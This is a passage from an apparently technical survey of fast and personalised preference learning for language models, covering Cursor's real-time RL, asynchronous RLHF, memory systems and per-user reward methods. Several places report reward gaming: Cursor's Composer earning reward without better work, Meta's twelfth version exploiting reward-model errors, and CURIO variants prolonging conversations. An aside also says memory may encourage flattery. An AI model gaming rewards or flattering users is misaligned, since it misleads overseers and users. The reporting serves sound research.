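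Which pairs are best to compare also depends on what the comparisons are for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that several earlier methods for choosing informative pairs did worse than random selection for building a preference dataset. Pairs with a large difference in quality worked better because they give a clearer signal. A close comparison can therefore be useful for training the reward model but poor for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this conflict by also training the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies.

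*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) separates the two purposes further. The policy generates 20 replies to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. If the votes are split, the system pays for a label on an informative pair. If the members mostly agree, the ensemble labels a pair it is confident about. These free labels train only the policy, so that the reward models are not trained on their own predictions. In tests that again used a reward model in place of people, with up to 30,000 paid labels, models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters reached higher win rates with AERO than with three other online methods. The lead over the strongest of these was clear for the larger model. For the smaller model it was consistent, but narrower than the leads over the other two.

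Active choice seems most useful when labels are expensive and a reward model can estimate its own uncertainty. Its advantage probably also depends on the kind of question. According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the number of labels that earlier online methods need can grow exponentially with the range of the reward, which is a problem for questions with one correct answer. The paper presents a method that needs a number of labels that grows only polynomially.

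### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's programmers use a model called Composer, which edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe how Cursor trains it on users' reactions:

1. The Cursor application records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and the company collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
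2. Software turns the responses into rewards. One part of the reward comes from the edits that Composer makes.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the model's weights and updates them.
4. The new version runs through a set of automated tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and their responses to it supply the data for the next cycle.

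The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. It is faster than the cycles in the previous sections mainly because it has no labelling contract and no week-long test before each release. Users also usually respond within an hour of an edit.

Cursor reports three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
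| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time to respond) | −10.3% |

All three are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The tests also do not show how much of the improvement came from speed. To measure that, Cursor would have to compare the five-hour cycle with a slower one that used the same amount of data.

Jackson and colleagues say that even short cycles need large batches, because the training signal is noisy even when it comes from the current model. This is probably because the improvements are small. If 10% of replies lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, an A/B test would need about 144,000 replies from each version to detect a 3.13% relative reduction in that rate, with the same error risks as in the earlier formula.

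Speed makes the data fresher, however. Because each cycle is short, nearly all the feedback concerns the version that Cursor is about to update. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. (Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work, a problem that fast cycles can both worsen and expose.)

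Cursor had already used a similar method for Tab, its tool for suggesting code as a programmer types. ZenML's *LLMOps database* reports a training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which handled over 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Accepting or ignoring a suggestion is a simple reaction that the software can record every time.

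### Is there a comparable case in chat?

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have documented a training cycle that takes only hours for a general chatbot. The most detailed account of repeated training on chat traffic is still by Nie and colleagues, whose cycle for Meta's AI characters took weeks. Each new version went to about 10% of users for a seven-day A/B test, so the test alone lasted more than 30 times as long as Cursor's whole cycle.

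Such a test caught a problem with the twelfth version. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, which looked like an unusually large improvement. But among people who used the characters, the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

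Some claims of faster updates have less evidence. *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor, reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's chatbot through public use. The post describes no training method and gives no results.

Chat is also a harder case than coding. A program can check whether an edit is still in the code an hour later, but a reader who likes an answer about laptops may close the window without giving any feedback.

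### Asynchronous training

Developers can also speed up the training stage. In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of replies, trains on them and then generates the next batch. In asynchronous training, generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, so the policy trains on replies that a slightly older version generated.

If generating a batch takes time $G$ and training on it takes time $T$, a synchronous step takes $G + T$ and an asynchronous step takes the longer of the two. The saving is greatest, at 50%, when the two times are equal. If generation takes 68% of the total, as in the earlier budget, the saving is at most 32% unless the developer also moves GPUs from training to generation.

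In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B synchronously and asynchronously, using one GPU for generation and seven for training. The asynchronous version learned from replies that were one step old. GPT-4o rated each model's replies above human-written ones 57.2% of the time, but asynchronous training took 38% less time.

The method can keep GPUs much busier when generation is much slower than training or when a few very long replies hold up the rest, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The method also needs a separate copy of the policy for generation, which takes another 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters.

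#### What staleness costs

A reply becomes stale if the policy changes before the reply is used for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates changes made while the model is writing a reply from those made while the finished reply waits for training. Longer replies and longer queues therefore both increase staleness. In its tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, allowing older replies slowed early learning.

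A common correction gives each reply a weight $w$, equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. As the two policies move apart, some weights become very large. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few replies then dominate each update and make it noisy. The effective sample size measures the loss:

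$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one reply in a batch of 512 has a weight of 100 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 36. The developer has paid to generate 512 replies but gets an update about as noisy as one from 36 equally weighted replies.

Staleness also limits how fast the policy can safely learn. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. With ten times as many updates between refreshes, the largest stable learning rate was about ten times lower, which can cancel much of the time saved. Unstable runs often improved for a while before they collapsed, and a lower learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse. A short test run can therefore look successful even if the full run will fail.

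How much staleness training can tolerate depends on the algorithm. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that old replies degraded performance much less with online DPO than with PPO, and less with larger policies than with smaller ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with different intervals between refreshes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

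| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO with a refresh every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| DPO with a refresh every 5 updates | 78.7% |
| Online DPO, with a refresh after every update | 83.1% |

Refreshing the replies regularly gave nearly all the benefit of online training, even without a refresh after every update. On mathematics problems, refreshing them only every 100 updates worked about as well as fully online training. Software scored the replies in both cases, so the experiment did not test the effect of collecting fresh human opinions.

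Better corrections can further reduce the effect of staleness. *GAC* (2026) describes a correction that let a model trained on replies up to 16 updates old score 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Models trained with other corrections scored four to five points lower. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports that staleness had a negligible effect after correction. Lambert adds that longer gaps between refreshes would make it easier to spread training across several data centres.

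Asynchronous training would do little to shorten the wait for a chatbot on the 36-day timetable, because cutting 38% from two days of policy training saves about 18 hours. The saving becomes important only after the developer has shortened data collection and testing, as Cursor has.

### What speed buys

Faster cycles give developers fresher data, and better-chosen comparisons let them buy fewer labels. Needing fewer labels saves more time when a service has few users. If each user rates one reply every five days, a million users would supply 200,000 ratings in a day and 20,000 in about two and a half hours, so cutting the number needed from 200,000 to 20,000 would save less than a day. With a thousand users, the same cut would shorten the wait from 1,000 days to 100. One user would need 274 years to supply 20,000 ratings.

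Even the most efficient methods in this section learn what users prefer on average. Suppose again that 70% of users want long answers and 30% want short ones. As choices accumulate, all 100 networks in the ensemble will predict that the long answer wins 70% of the time. Their variance will fall to nearly zero, and the procedure will stop selecting that comparison. The filter in *AERO* would remove the comparison outright, because it discards pairs whose predicted chance of winning is between about 29% and 71%. This makes sense for a single shared model, which has nothing more to learn from the comparison. But asking a particular user to make that choice would help a system learn which length that user wants.

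Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Cursor's Composer model for particular organisations or kinds of work. An organisation can produce far more feedback than one person, and its programmers may share conventions that others do not. Each version would still average the preferences of everyone who used it.

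## Adapting through the conversation and stored memory

The least resource-intensive way to adapt to one user is to put information about that user in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. A note that the user wants short answers to shopping questions takes up about a dozen tokens, whereas the rank-16 adapter described earlier takes up 84 MB. The note affects only that user's conversations and takes effect as soon as the model processes it. The hard part is deciding what the note should contain and when it applies.

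### From a remark to a stored preference

The table shows how a simple memory system handles "shorter, please" in six steps. The user says this on Monday about the six-paragraph answer on laptops, then starts a new conversation on Tuesday and asks which monitor to buy.

| Step | What the system should do | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (Monday) | Treat the remark as a comment on the last reply | Ignore it because the user did not say "remember" |
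| Decide the scope (Monday) | Link it to shopping questions | Apply it to every subject |
| Write it down (Monday) | Save "asked for a shorter answer about laptops", with the date | Save "likes brevity", with no date or evidence |
| Retrieve (Tuesday) | Find the note and add it to the prompt | Miss it because it mentions laptops, not monitors |
| Apply (Tuesday) | Answer in two paragraphs | Leave out a fact the user needs |
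| Revise or delete (later) | Narrow the note if the user asks for more detail | Keep the old note, so the user has to ask every time |

Monday's shorter reply needs no stored memory, because the remark is still in the context. Tuesday's reply depends mostly on the second step. The user may have been in a hurry on Monday, may want brief shopping advice, or may dislike long answers on any subject. A cautious system would save the narrowest useful interpretation along with the remark itself, and broaden it if the user later asks for shorter answers about travel and cooking too. It could also ask whether to keep future answers this short. At the rating rate assumed earlier, one answer could replace 22 ratings collected over 110 days.

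If the software writes its notes from old conversations, it also needs to record which notes the user has deleted. Otherwise, it may reread a conversation and write a deleted note again.

Retrieval is simple when a user has few enough notes to insert them all, but with hundreds the system has to choose. In *IP-Dialog*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of reasoning about which information to use, on synthetic conversations that hinted at facts such as the user's age, profession or health. The best method was to name the kinds of facts that mattered to the question, infer those facts, and then answer. It worked better than answering directly or inferring everything about the user first. For the monitor question, a system using this method would look for notes about budget, eyesight and answer length, and ignore one about a pollen allergy.

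### How slow training can teach fast adaptation

A model's shared weights can store the skill of working out a user's tastes from a conversation, even though they cannot store every user's tastes. Suppose a developer trains a policy on conversations with many different users and rewards each conversation according to that user's preferences. A policy that finds out what each user wants will earn more reward than one that treats everyone alike and so disappoints some of them, and training therefore reinforces this behaviour. The training still takes weeks, but the resulting model can adapt within a few turns without changing its weights.

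Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, describe this skill as updating a belief. Let $b_t(u)$ be the probability, after $t$ turns, that the user is of type $u$. An ideal system would update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(u) \;\propto\; P(\text{next message} \mid \text{conversation so far},\, u)\; b_t(u)$$

In the earlier example, 30% of users wanted short answers. Suppose that 40% of those users would type "shorter, please" after a long answer, compared with 2% of the others. Once a user types it, the chance that they want short answers rises from 30% to about 90%, which is a good reason for the model to write a short answer.

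Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble teaching this skill because the reward usually arrives at the end of the conversation. The training algorithm cannot easily tell which early question led to a good recommendation ten messages later. Wan and colleagues therefore add a reward after each turn for learning about the user. Their method, CURIO, uses four models: the policy in training, a simulated user, a reward model that scores the whole conversation, and a user model that guesses the user's type after every turn. The most successful version in their main test pays

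$$R_t = \gamma\, b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$$

where $u^*$ is the user's true type, which the researchers know because they invented the user, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one. If a question raises the user model's probability for the true type from 12.5% to 50%, the policy earns a bonus of about 0.375. The total reward combines these bonuses with the final score and subtracts a KL penalty.

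In the main test, the policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, acted as a health adviser. Each simulated user had a backstory based on 20 attributes, and a fixed rule matched those attributes to one of eight exercise plans. The policy had to ask questions and then recommend the right plan.

| Training | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward at the end | 68.5% |
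| Reinforcement learning with the curiosity reward added | 87.5% |

Each figure comes from 200 conversations, so the 19-point gain from curiosity is much too large to be due to chance. The policy without the bonus kept improving on its training users but did not improve as much on new ones. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and exercise plans instead of learning what to ask.

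The form of the bonus matters. Another version rewarded the user model's accuracy after every turn, and the policy learned to prolong the conversation. Once the user model was 50% sure of the user's true type, each further turn added 0.375 to the total bonus, even if the policy learned nothing new about the user. With the version that rewards changes in accuracy, the bonuses add up to roughly the final belief in the true type minus the initial one, so merely prolonging the conversation adds nothing. Other versions rewarded certainty without checking whether the user model's guess was right. In a teaching task, this led the policy to insist on hands-on activities with students who had said they preferred stories.

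Rewarding curiosity can also make a conversation worse. In the teaching task, students preferred either stories or hands-on activities, and Gemini compared the policies' conversations in pairs. The version that rewarded accuracy every turn beat ordinary reinforcement learning 92% of the time on personalisation, but only 13% on overall quality. A version that rewarded increases in the logarithm of the probability beat ordinary reinforcement learning on both measures, 76% of the time on personalisation and 54% on quality. The quality comparison gave ordinary reinforcement learning an advantage, because its reward model had learned from judgements made with the same instructions.

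Both training and testing used simulated users, whose traits never changed. These users also answered every question, whereas someone who wants a quick laptop recommendation may not be willing to answer a series of them. To learn how long an answer a user prefers, it may be better to give a short answer and offer more detail than to ask.

### Training a model to write a profile

Zhao and colleagues go a step further and train the model to write down what it has inferred. After each user message, their model produces a list of attributes and values as well as a reply. The profile reward compares this list, $\hat{P}_t$, with the simulated user's true profile, $P$:

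$$R_t^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat{P}_t \cap P|}{|\hat{P}_t| + |P|}$$

If the true profile has ten entries and the model lists five, four of them correctly, the score is 8/15, or 0.53. Adding five wrong guesses would lower it to 8/20, or 0.40, so this scoring discourages guessing.

For the second reward, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the reply fits the inferred profile and whether it is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. A reply that lacks any of the last five qualities gets no reward. GPT-4o-mini also simulates the users and reveals each profile gradually. Zhao and colleagues used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum of the two rewards.

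They tested it on ALOE, a benchmark that scores how well replies fit a user's profile. One version used the same profile format as the training data, and the other introduced new kinds of attributes.

| Model and method | Familiar format | New attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no adaptation | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, prompted to criticise its own replies | 52.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 44.3 | 24.4 |
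| Qwen, DPO | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen, profile and response rewards | 73.4 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to criticise its own replies | 74.6 | 54.7 |

These results put GPT-4o slightly ahead on the second test, although Zhao and colleagues say their model leads. The method's clearest benefit is bringing a small model's performance close to that of a much larger one. A developer who already uses a strong model may get much of this benefit from a prompt.

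The response reward contributed more than the profile reward. Training with it alone gave a score of 66.2 in the familiar format, compared with 45.5 for the profile reward alone. Knowing about a user does not guarantee a suitable reply, so a developer should test the replies as well as the notes.

The written profile also helped the model adapt when a user's preferences changed. When the researchers switched the preferences at the sixth turn, the DPO model's score fell from 71.6 to 25.7, while the profile-writing model scored 70.3 at that turn and 82.4 by the ninth. In a separate 70-turn conversation, its profile score rose from 9 to 53 by turn 50 and then levelled off, close to the maximum possible given what the user had revealed.

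### Full history or a short memory

Many users never state a preference as plainly as "shorter, please". Someone who asks for help with an email to a restaurant may reveal a dietary restriction without asking the chatbot to remember it. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from such hints. It simulates 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of them revealed during tasks such as editing, translation and asking for advice. A model receives a user's past conversations and answers a new question, either by picking the reply that suits the user from four plausible ones or by writing its own.

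The OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5, answered 37–48% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference. The models' main difficulty was therefore interpreting the hints, and a longer context window would not have solved it.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO in two ways. One version read the full history. The other divided the history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and kept a memory of at most 2,048 tokens:

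$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q)$$

The model $f_\theta$ reads chunk $C_i$ and the old memory $M_{i-1}$ and writes a new memory $M_i$. After the last of the $T$ chunks, it answers question $q$ from the final memory alone, so it cannot recover anything it dropped. It writes the memory without access to the question, so it has to learn what is likely to matter later.

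| Model | Text it answered from | Multiple choice | Written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | Full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen | Full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen | Short memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

GPT-5-Chat was at a disadvantage because the two Qwen models had trained on 18,000 questions of the same kind. Copies of GPT-5-Chat also judged the written replies in both training and testing, so the Qwen models may have learned to write replies that GPT-5-Chat rates highly. The comparison between the two Qwen models is fairer, and it suggests that a short memory can work at least as well as the full history, though the 1.4-point lead on multiple choice is small.

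The short memory is also cheaper to use. Reading 32,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model costs about a quarter of a cent in GPU time, by the method in the earlier budget. Rereading them for each of a user's 20 daily messages would cost about $1.57 a month, or $1.57 million a month for a million users. Reading a 2,000-token memory instead would cost about $98,000 a month for the same million users. Caching the processed history would narrow this gap but take up GPU memory.

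Writing the memory also takes up to about 65,000 tokens, because the model reads the whole history once and rereads and rewrites the memory at each of eight steps. The memory therefore saves work only from the third question onwards, so it suits a regular user better than someone who visits once.

### Correcting a profile from its mistakes

A memory system can also test its notes by using them to predict what the user will do. Wu (2026), in *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, describes a system called IRIS that works this way:

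1. A language model reads recent interactions and lists signs of preference, such as corrections and rephrased requests.
2. It turns the list into a paragraph about the user, called a persona.
3. It uses the persona to predict the user's next action or choice.
4. If the prediction is too far from what the user does, the model revises the parts of the persona that seem responsible.
5. The software compares the old and new personas. If their meanings differ by more than a set amount, it merges them instead of accepting the whole revision.

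Suppose the persona records that the user enjoys thorough explanations. The system predicts that the user will accept a long answer about monitors, but the user again types "shorter, please". The wrong prediction would prompt a revision of the persona, and the last step would prevent one remark from rewriting all of it.

The evidence for IRIS is weak. In the main test, a model read the posting history of 100 Reddit users and predicted how each had judged someone else's behaviour in an unrelated dispute. It was right 61% of the time with IRIS personas, 58% with no information about the user and 56% with the user's recent posts. A difference of three people in 100 could easily be due to chance, and Wu ran the test only once. The task is also a poor measure of whether a persona improves a chatbot's replies.

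Interaction logs are ambiguous as well. Wu points out that a user who rephrases a request may be unhappy with the reply or just thinking the problem through, and one who leaves may have found the answer or lost interest. Explicit remarks are much safer to learn from. IRIS also calls a language model several times per interaction, which adds cost and possibly delay.

### How ChatGPT's memory works

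ChatGPT's memory has moved from explicit notes towards inferred ones. Its first version, which OpenAI dates to April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A remark like "shorter, please" is a much weaker cue. The saved notes also went out of date and, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Thurrott, a technology news site, sometimes contradicted one another.

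In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that automatically organises memories from past chats. The company says the process was not good enough to work alone, so it was used to supplement the saved notes. A new version followed in June 2026, first for paying users in the United States. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that this version updates memories as time passes. For example, it can change a planned trip to Singapore into a past one.

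According to OpenAI, users can read a summary of these memories, correct or add information, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. But the summary is incomplete. Glasp, a web-highlighting service, complains in a post about the update that users no longer see the memory itself, which makes wrong inferences harder to find.

The same post reports that success on OpenAI's internal test of recall for facts, such as travel dates, rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the new one. This result does not show how often the system infers the right preference from a remark or applies it to the right questions.

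### Wrong notes, changed tastes and preferences without words

A misunderstood remark affects one reply, but a wrong note affects every reply that uses it. Suppose each note has a 90% chance of being right. If the system inserts 20 independent notes, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. A wrong note can also hide the evidence against it, because a system that has recorded a taste for short answers stops showing the user long ones. (Memory may also encourage a model to flatter users by repeating their opinions back to them.)

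Jiang and colleagues' results show where such errors are likely. On average, the models they tested identified 49% of preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user's background, but only 33% of those that went against one. The models also confused users with other people, with accuracy falling from 42% for the user's own preferences to 18% when they had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's. A user who asks a chatbot to polish a friend's message about hating long emails may get shorter answers from then on. Saving the sentence each note was based on would help the software or the user catch such mistakes.

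The last step in IRIS protects a persona from one unusual remark, but it also slows the response to a real change of taste. If each merge moved the persona 40% of the way to the new taste, three merges would cover 78% of the distance. A user who types "from now on, give me the details" has stated the new taste directly, so the system should replace the old note at once and keep the slower process for tastes it infers from behaviour.

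Some preferences are hard to put into words at all. A user may enjoy a certain dry humour or sentence rhythm without being able to describe it, and a note such as "likes a natural tone" would tell the model almost nothing. Examples may work better. In a small pilot, Wu asked a model which of two statements the author of an autobiography was more likely to have made. It was right 94% of the time when it read the author's recent passages, compared with 81% when it read an IRIS persona that included two short quotations. The test rewarded similar wording, which favours raw text, but similar wording is often what matters when a user wants a reply in a particular style. A memory could therefore keep a few replies that the user liked alongside its notes. (Developers can also train the weights to match a written profile, but that cannot supply a preference the profile leaves out.)

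## Learning one user's preferences while the model stays fixed

Users who cannot describe what they like can often still tell which of two replies they prefer. The methods in this section keep the language model frozen and fit a small scoring function to each user's choices. They then use its scores to steer the next reply or to select one of several finished replies.

The simplest score has a single weight, $w$, for brevity. If one reply is a unit briefer than the other, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that the user picks it at $\sigma(w)$. Each time the user does pick it, a training step of size 1 raises the weight by the part of the choice that the score failed to predict:

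$$w \leftarrow w + \big(1 - \sigma(w)\big)$$

Suppose the weight starts at 0 and the user picks the shorter reply three times.

| Choice | Predicted chance of short | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 62% | +0.38 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 71% | +0.29 | 1.17 |

The predicted chance of choosing the shorter reply is now 76%. The steps shrink because each choice is less surprising than the last. If the user then picks a longer reply, the weight drops by 0.76 to 0.41, and the predicted chance falls to 60%. The arithmetic takes a fraction of a second, so the new weight can affect the next reply.

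Real replies differ in many ways at once. If a user picks the shorter of two replies and it also lacks bullet points, the choice may have had nothing to do with length, and only another comparison can show whether it did. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that learns from such comparisons while trying to show good replies. Choosing informative comparisons for a shared model involves a similar trade-off, but when learning one user's preferences, the person judging an experimental reply is also the one who needed an answer.

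### Steering each token

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, apply the user's score to every token as the model writes, a technique called guided decoding. For each candidate token $v$, their software calculates

$$\text{Score}(v) = \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid y_{<p}) + \omega\, r([y_{<p}, v])$$

The first term is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the token, given the text so far, $y_{<p}$. The second is the user's score for that text with the token added, multiplied by a weight $\omega$. Suppose an answer about laptops could start with "There", which has a probability of 0.5, or "Buy", which has 0.3. If the user's score is 0.1 for "There" and 0.4 for "Buy", then with $\omega = 1$ the totals are 0.6 and 0.7, and the reply starts with "Buy".

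Each interaction has four steps:

1. The software writes an exploiting reply, always taking the token with the highest total.
2. Alongside it, the software writes an exploring reply, adding a bonus for tokens that would make the comparison more informative.
3. The user picks one of the two replies.
4. A background process retrains the score, a small neural network, on all the user's choices so far. If another message arrives before it finishes, the software uses the previous version.

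The bonus is proportional to

$$u(v) = \big\|\nabla r([y_2, v]) - \nabla r([y_1, v_1])\big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the exploiting and exploring replies so far, and $v_1$ is the token just added to the first. Each gradient $\nabla r$ records how the score for a text would respond to a change in each of the network's weights. The matrix $V$ accumulates the differences that earlier pairs have already tested, and the norm gives less credit for repeating them. After several comparisons of long and short replies, the bonus therefore favours a difference in something else, such as tone.

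In a test with a preference for concise replies, this bonus raised the score after 20 choices to 0.64 on a separate reward model's scale, compared with 0.51 when the exploring reply was a random sample. Rewarding tokens the language model was uncertain about gave only 0.53. A model can be unsure how to word a sentence even when the choice of words would reveal nothing about the user.

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on four preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting) with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest alternative, AMULET, also steers tokens, but Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, list it among methods that take the preference as text and don't ask the user for comparisons. T-POP's average score was 28.0% higher than AMULET's on Qwen2-7B and 19.9% higher on Mistral-7B.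 On Llama-3.1-8B the two nearly tied, at 0.535 and 0.5325.

Most of T-POP's improvement came within 20 interactions. Scores peaked after 40 to 60 interactions and then stayed level or fell slightly, perhaps because the network overfitted. The table shows early progress on one dataset, for Llama and a preference for concise responses.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.39 |
| Prompt stating the preference | 0.44 |
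| T-POP after 5 choices | 0.56 |
| T-POP after 10 choices | 0.63 |
| T-POP after training | 0.66 |
| AMULET | 0.67 |

T-POP's advantage over a prompt depends on the judge when the preference is as easy to state as brevity. GPT-4o chose T-POP's concise replies over the unadapted models' replies 86–90% of the time, and chose those produced by a prompt stating the preference 86–91% of the time. In a smaller check with Llama, two other AI judges put T-POP 10 to 25 points ahead of the prompt.

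Mistaken choices lowered the score only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.649 when each label had a 30% chance of being reversed. An untrained network scored 0.451. But the score was still 0.610 at a 50% chance, when the labels should contain almost no information about what the user wants. About three-quarters of the improvement over the untrained network remained, so something other than the user's choices may have produced much of it. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the method tolerates careless clicks than the small drop at 30% suggests.

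GPT-4o also simulated the users, each of whom had one preference that never changed. It was instructed to judge how well a reply matched that preference, not the reply's general quality, so a concise reply could win even if it left out something important. A real person choosing a laptop would mind that omission more.

T-POP is also slow. It took 23.26 seconds per query with replies capped at 128 tokens, while AMULET took 11.25 seconds. At 0.18 seconds per token, T-POP would take 68 seconds to generate a reply of 378 tokens, the median length in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

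### Placing a new user on shared dimensions

T-POP learns each user's taste from nothing. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume instead that people's tastes vary along a few shared dimensions, such as concise to elaborate or formal to informal. Their method, PReF, gives user $i$ the score

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{i,j}\, \phi_j(x,y)$$

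The functions $\phi_j$ measure a reply on each dimension and are the same for everyone, while the weights $\lambda_{i,j}$ are specific to each user. Suppose a user has a weight of 1.2 for brevity and −0.3 for formality. A reply that measures 0.8 on brevity and 0.5 on formality scores 0.81, and one that measures 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.21. The predicted chance that the user chooses the first reply is $\sigma(0.60)$, or about 65%.

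To find the dimensions, a developer needs choices from many people about the same pairs of replies. The choices form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. PReF approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones, one holding the users' weights and the other the replies' measurements. In the experiments, using more than about six dimensions added little.

PReF then fits only a few weights for each new user, using logistic regression, the many-dimensional version of the brevity calculation above. For each question, it chooses the pair of replies about which its prediction is most uncertain. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

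For simulated users with preferences about traits such as length, PReF's replies beat the unadapted ones 77% of the time after five choices by the user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to perform equally well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on people. They showed 28 volunteers 30 pairs of replies each, used the first 15 choices to learn each volunteer's tastes, and used the other 15 pairs to compare personalised replies with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The volunteers, who did not know about this division, preferred the personalised replies 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is better evidence than a simulation, though the volunteers judged answers to supplied prompts rather than to their own questions.

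Another experiment compared choices with written preferences. Participants in PRISM had each described how they wanted a model to behave. Replies that followed these descriptions beat unadapted replies 61.9% of the time, while PReF reached 76.7% with five choices. Language models made many of the choices in this experiment in place of the participants, so the higher rate may not show that people's choices reveal tastes they leave out of their descriptions.

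The shared dimensions also limit what PReF can learn. If none of them captures dry humour, the system cannot learn that a user enjoys it, however many choices the user makes. Finding better dimensions requires data in which many people judge the same replies, which most public datasets don't provide. Even the volunteers' scores were based on dimensions learned from simulated users.

### Easing the cold start

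Shared dimensions reduce how much the system must learn about a new user. Data from earlier users can also provide a starting guess. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, for example, the system uses the average user's tastes for a new user until it receives some feedback.

Correlations between preferences can improve the guess further. Suppose a new user's first two choices raise the chance that the user prefers short answers from 30% to 87%, by Bayes' rule as before. If 80% of people who prefer short answers dislike tables, and 30% of other people do, the chance that this user dislikes tables rises from 45% to 74% without the system asking about tables.

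*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns how preferences correlate from complete profiles of earlier users. It uses those correlations to choose questions and infer the preferences it hasn't asked about. Its replies matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed 2.5 to 15 times fewer interactions.

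A developer launching a new service has no existing user profiles. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies this case with CODuel, an algorithm that has to learn about the population from the same sessions it serves people in.

### Regret, or what learning costs the user

In CODuel's test, a simulated student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system chooses two of six teaching styles and answers in each: rigorous proofs, worked examples, guiding questions, intuition and analogies, a concise cheat-sheet, or patient step-by-step coaching. The student picks one of the two answers. After the last question, a new student takes over.

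A system could learn quickly by showing many unsuitable answers, but the student would have to read them. Regret measures this cost. If $U(p)$ is the value of style $p$ to the student for the current question and $p^*$ is the best style, the regret from showing $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$R = 2U(p^*) - U(p_1) - U(p_2)$$

Suppose the cheat-sheet is worth 0.9, worked examples 0.8 and proofs 0.4. Showing the cheat-sheet and proofs gives a regret of 0.5. Even the best pair, the cheat-sheet and worked examples, gives 0.1, because the two styles must differ. Puech and colleagues subtract this unavoidable 0.1, leaving an excess regret of 0.4.

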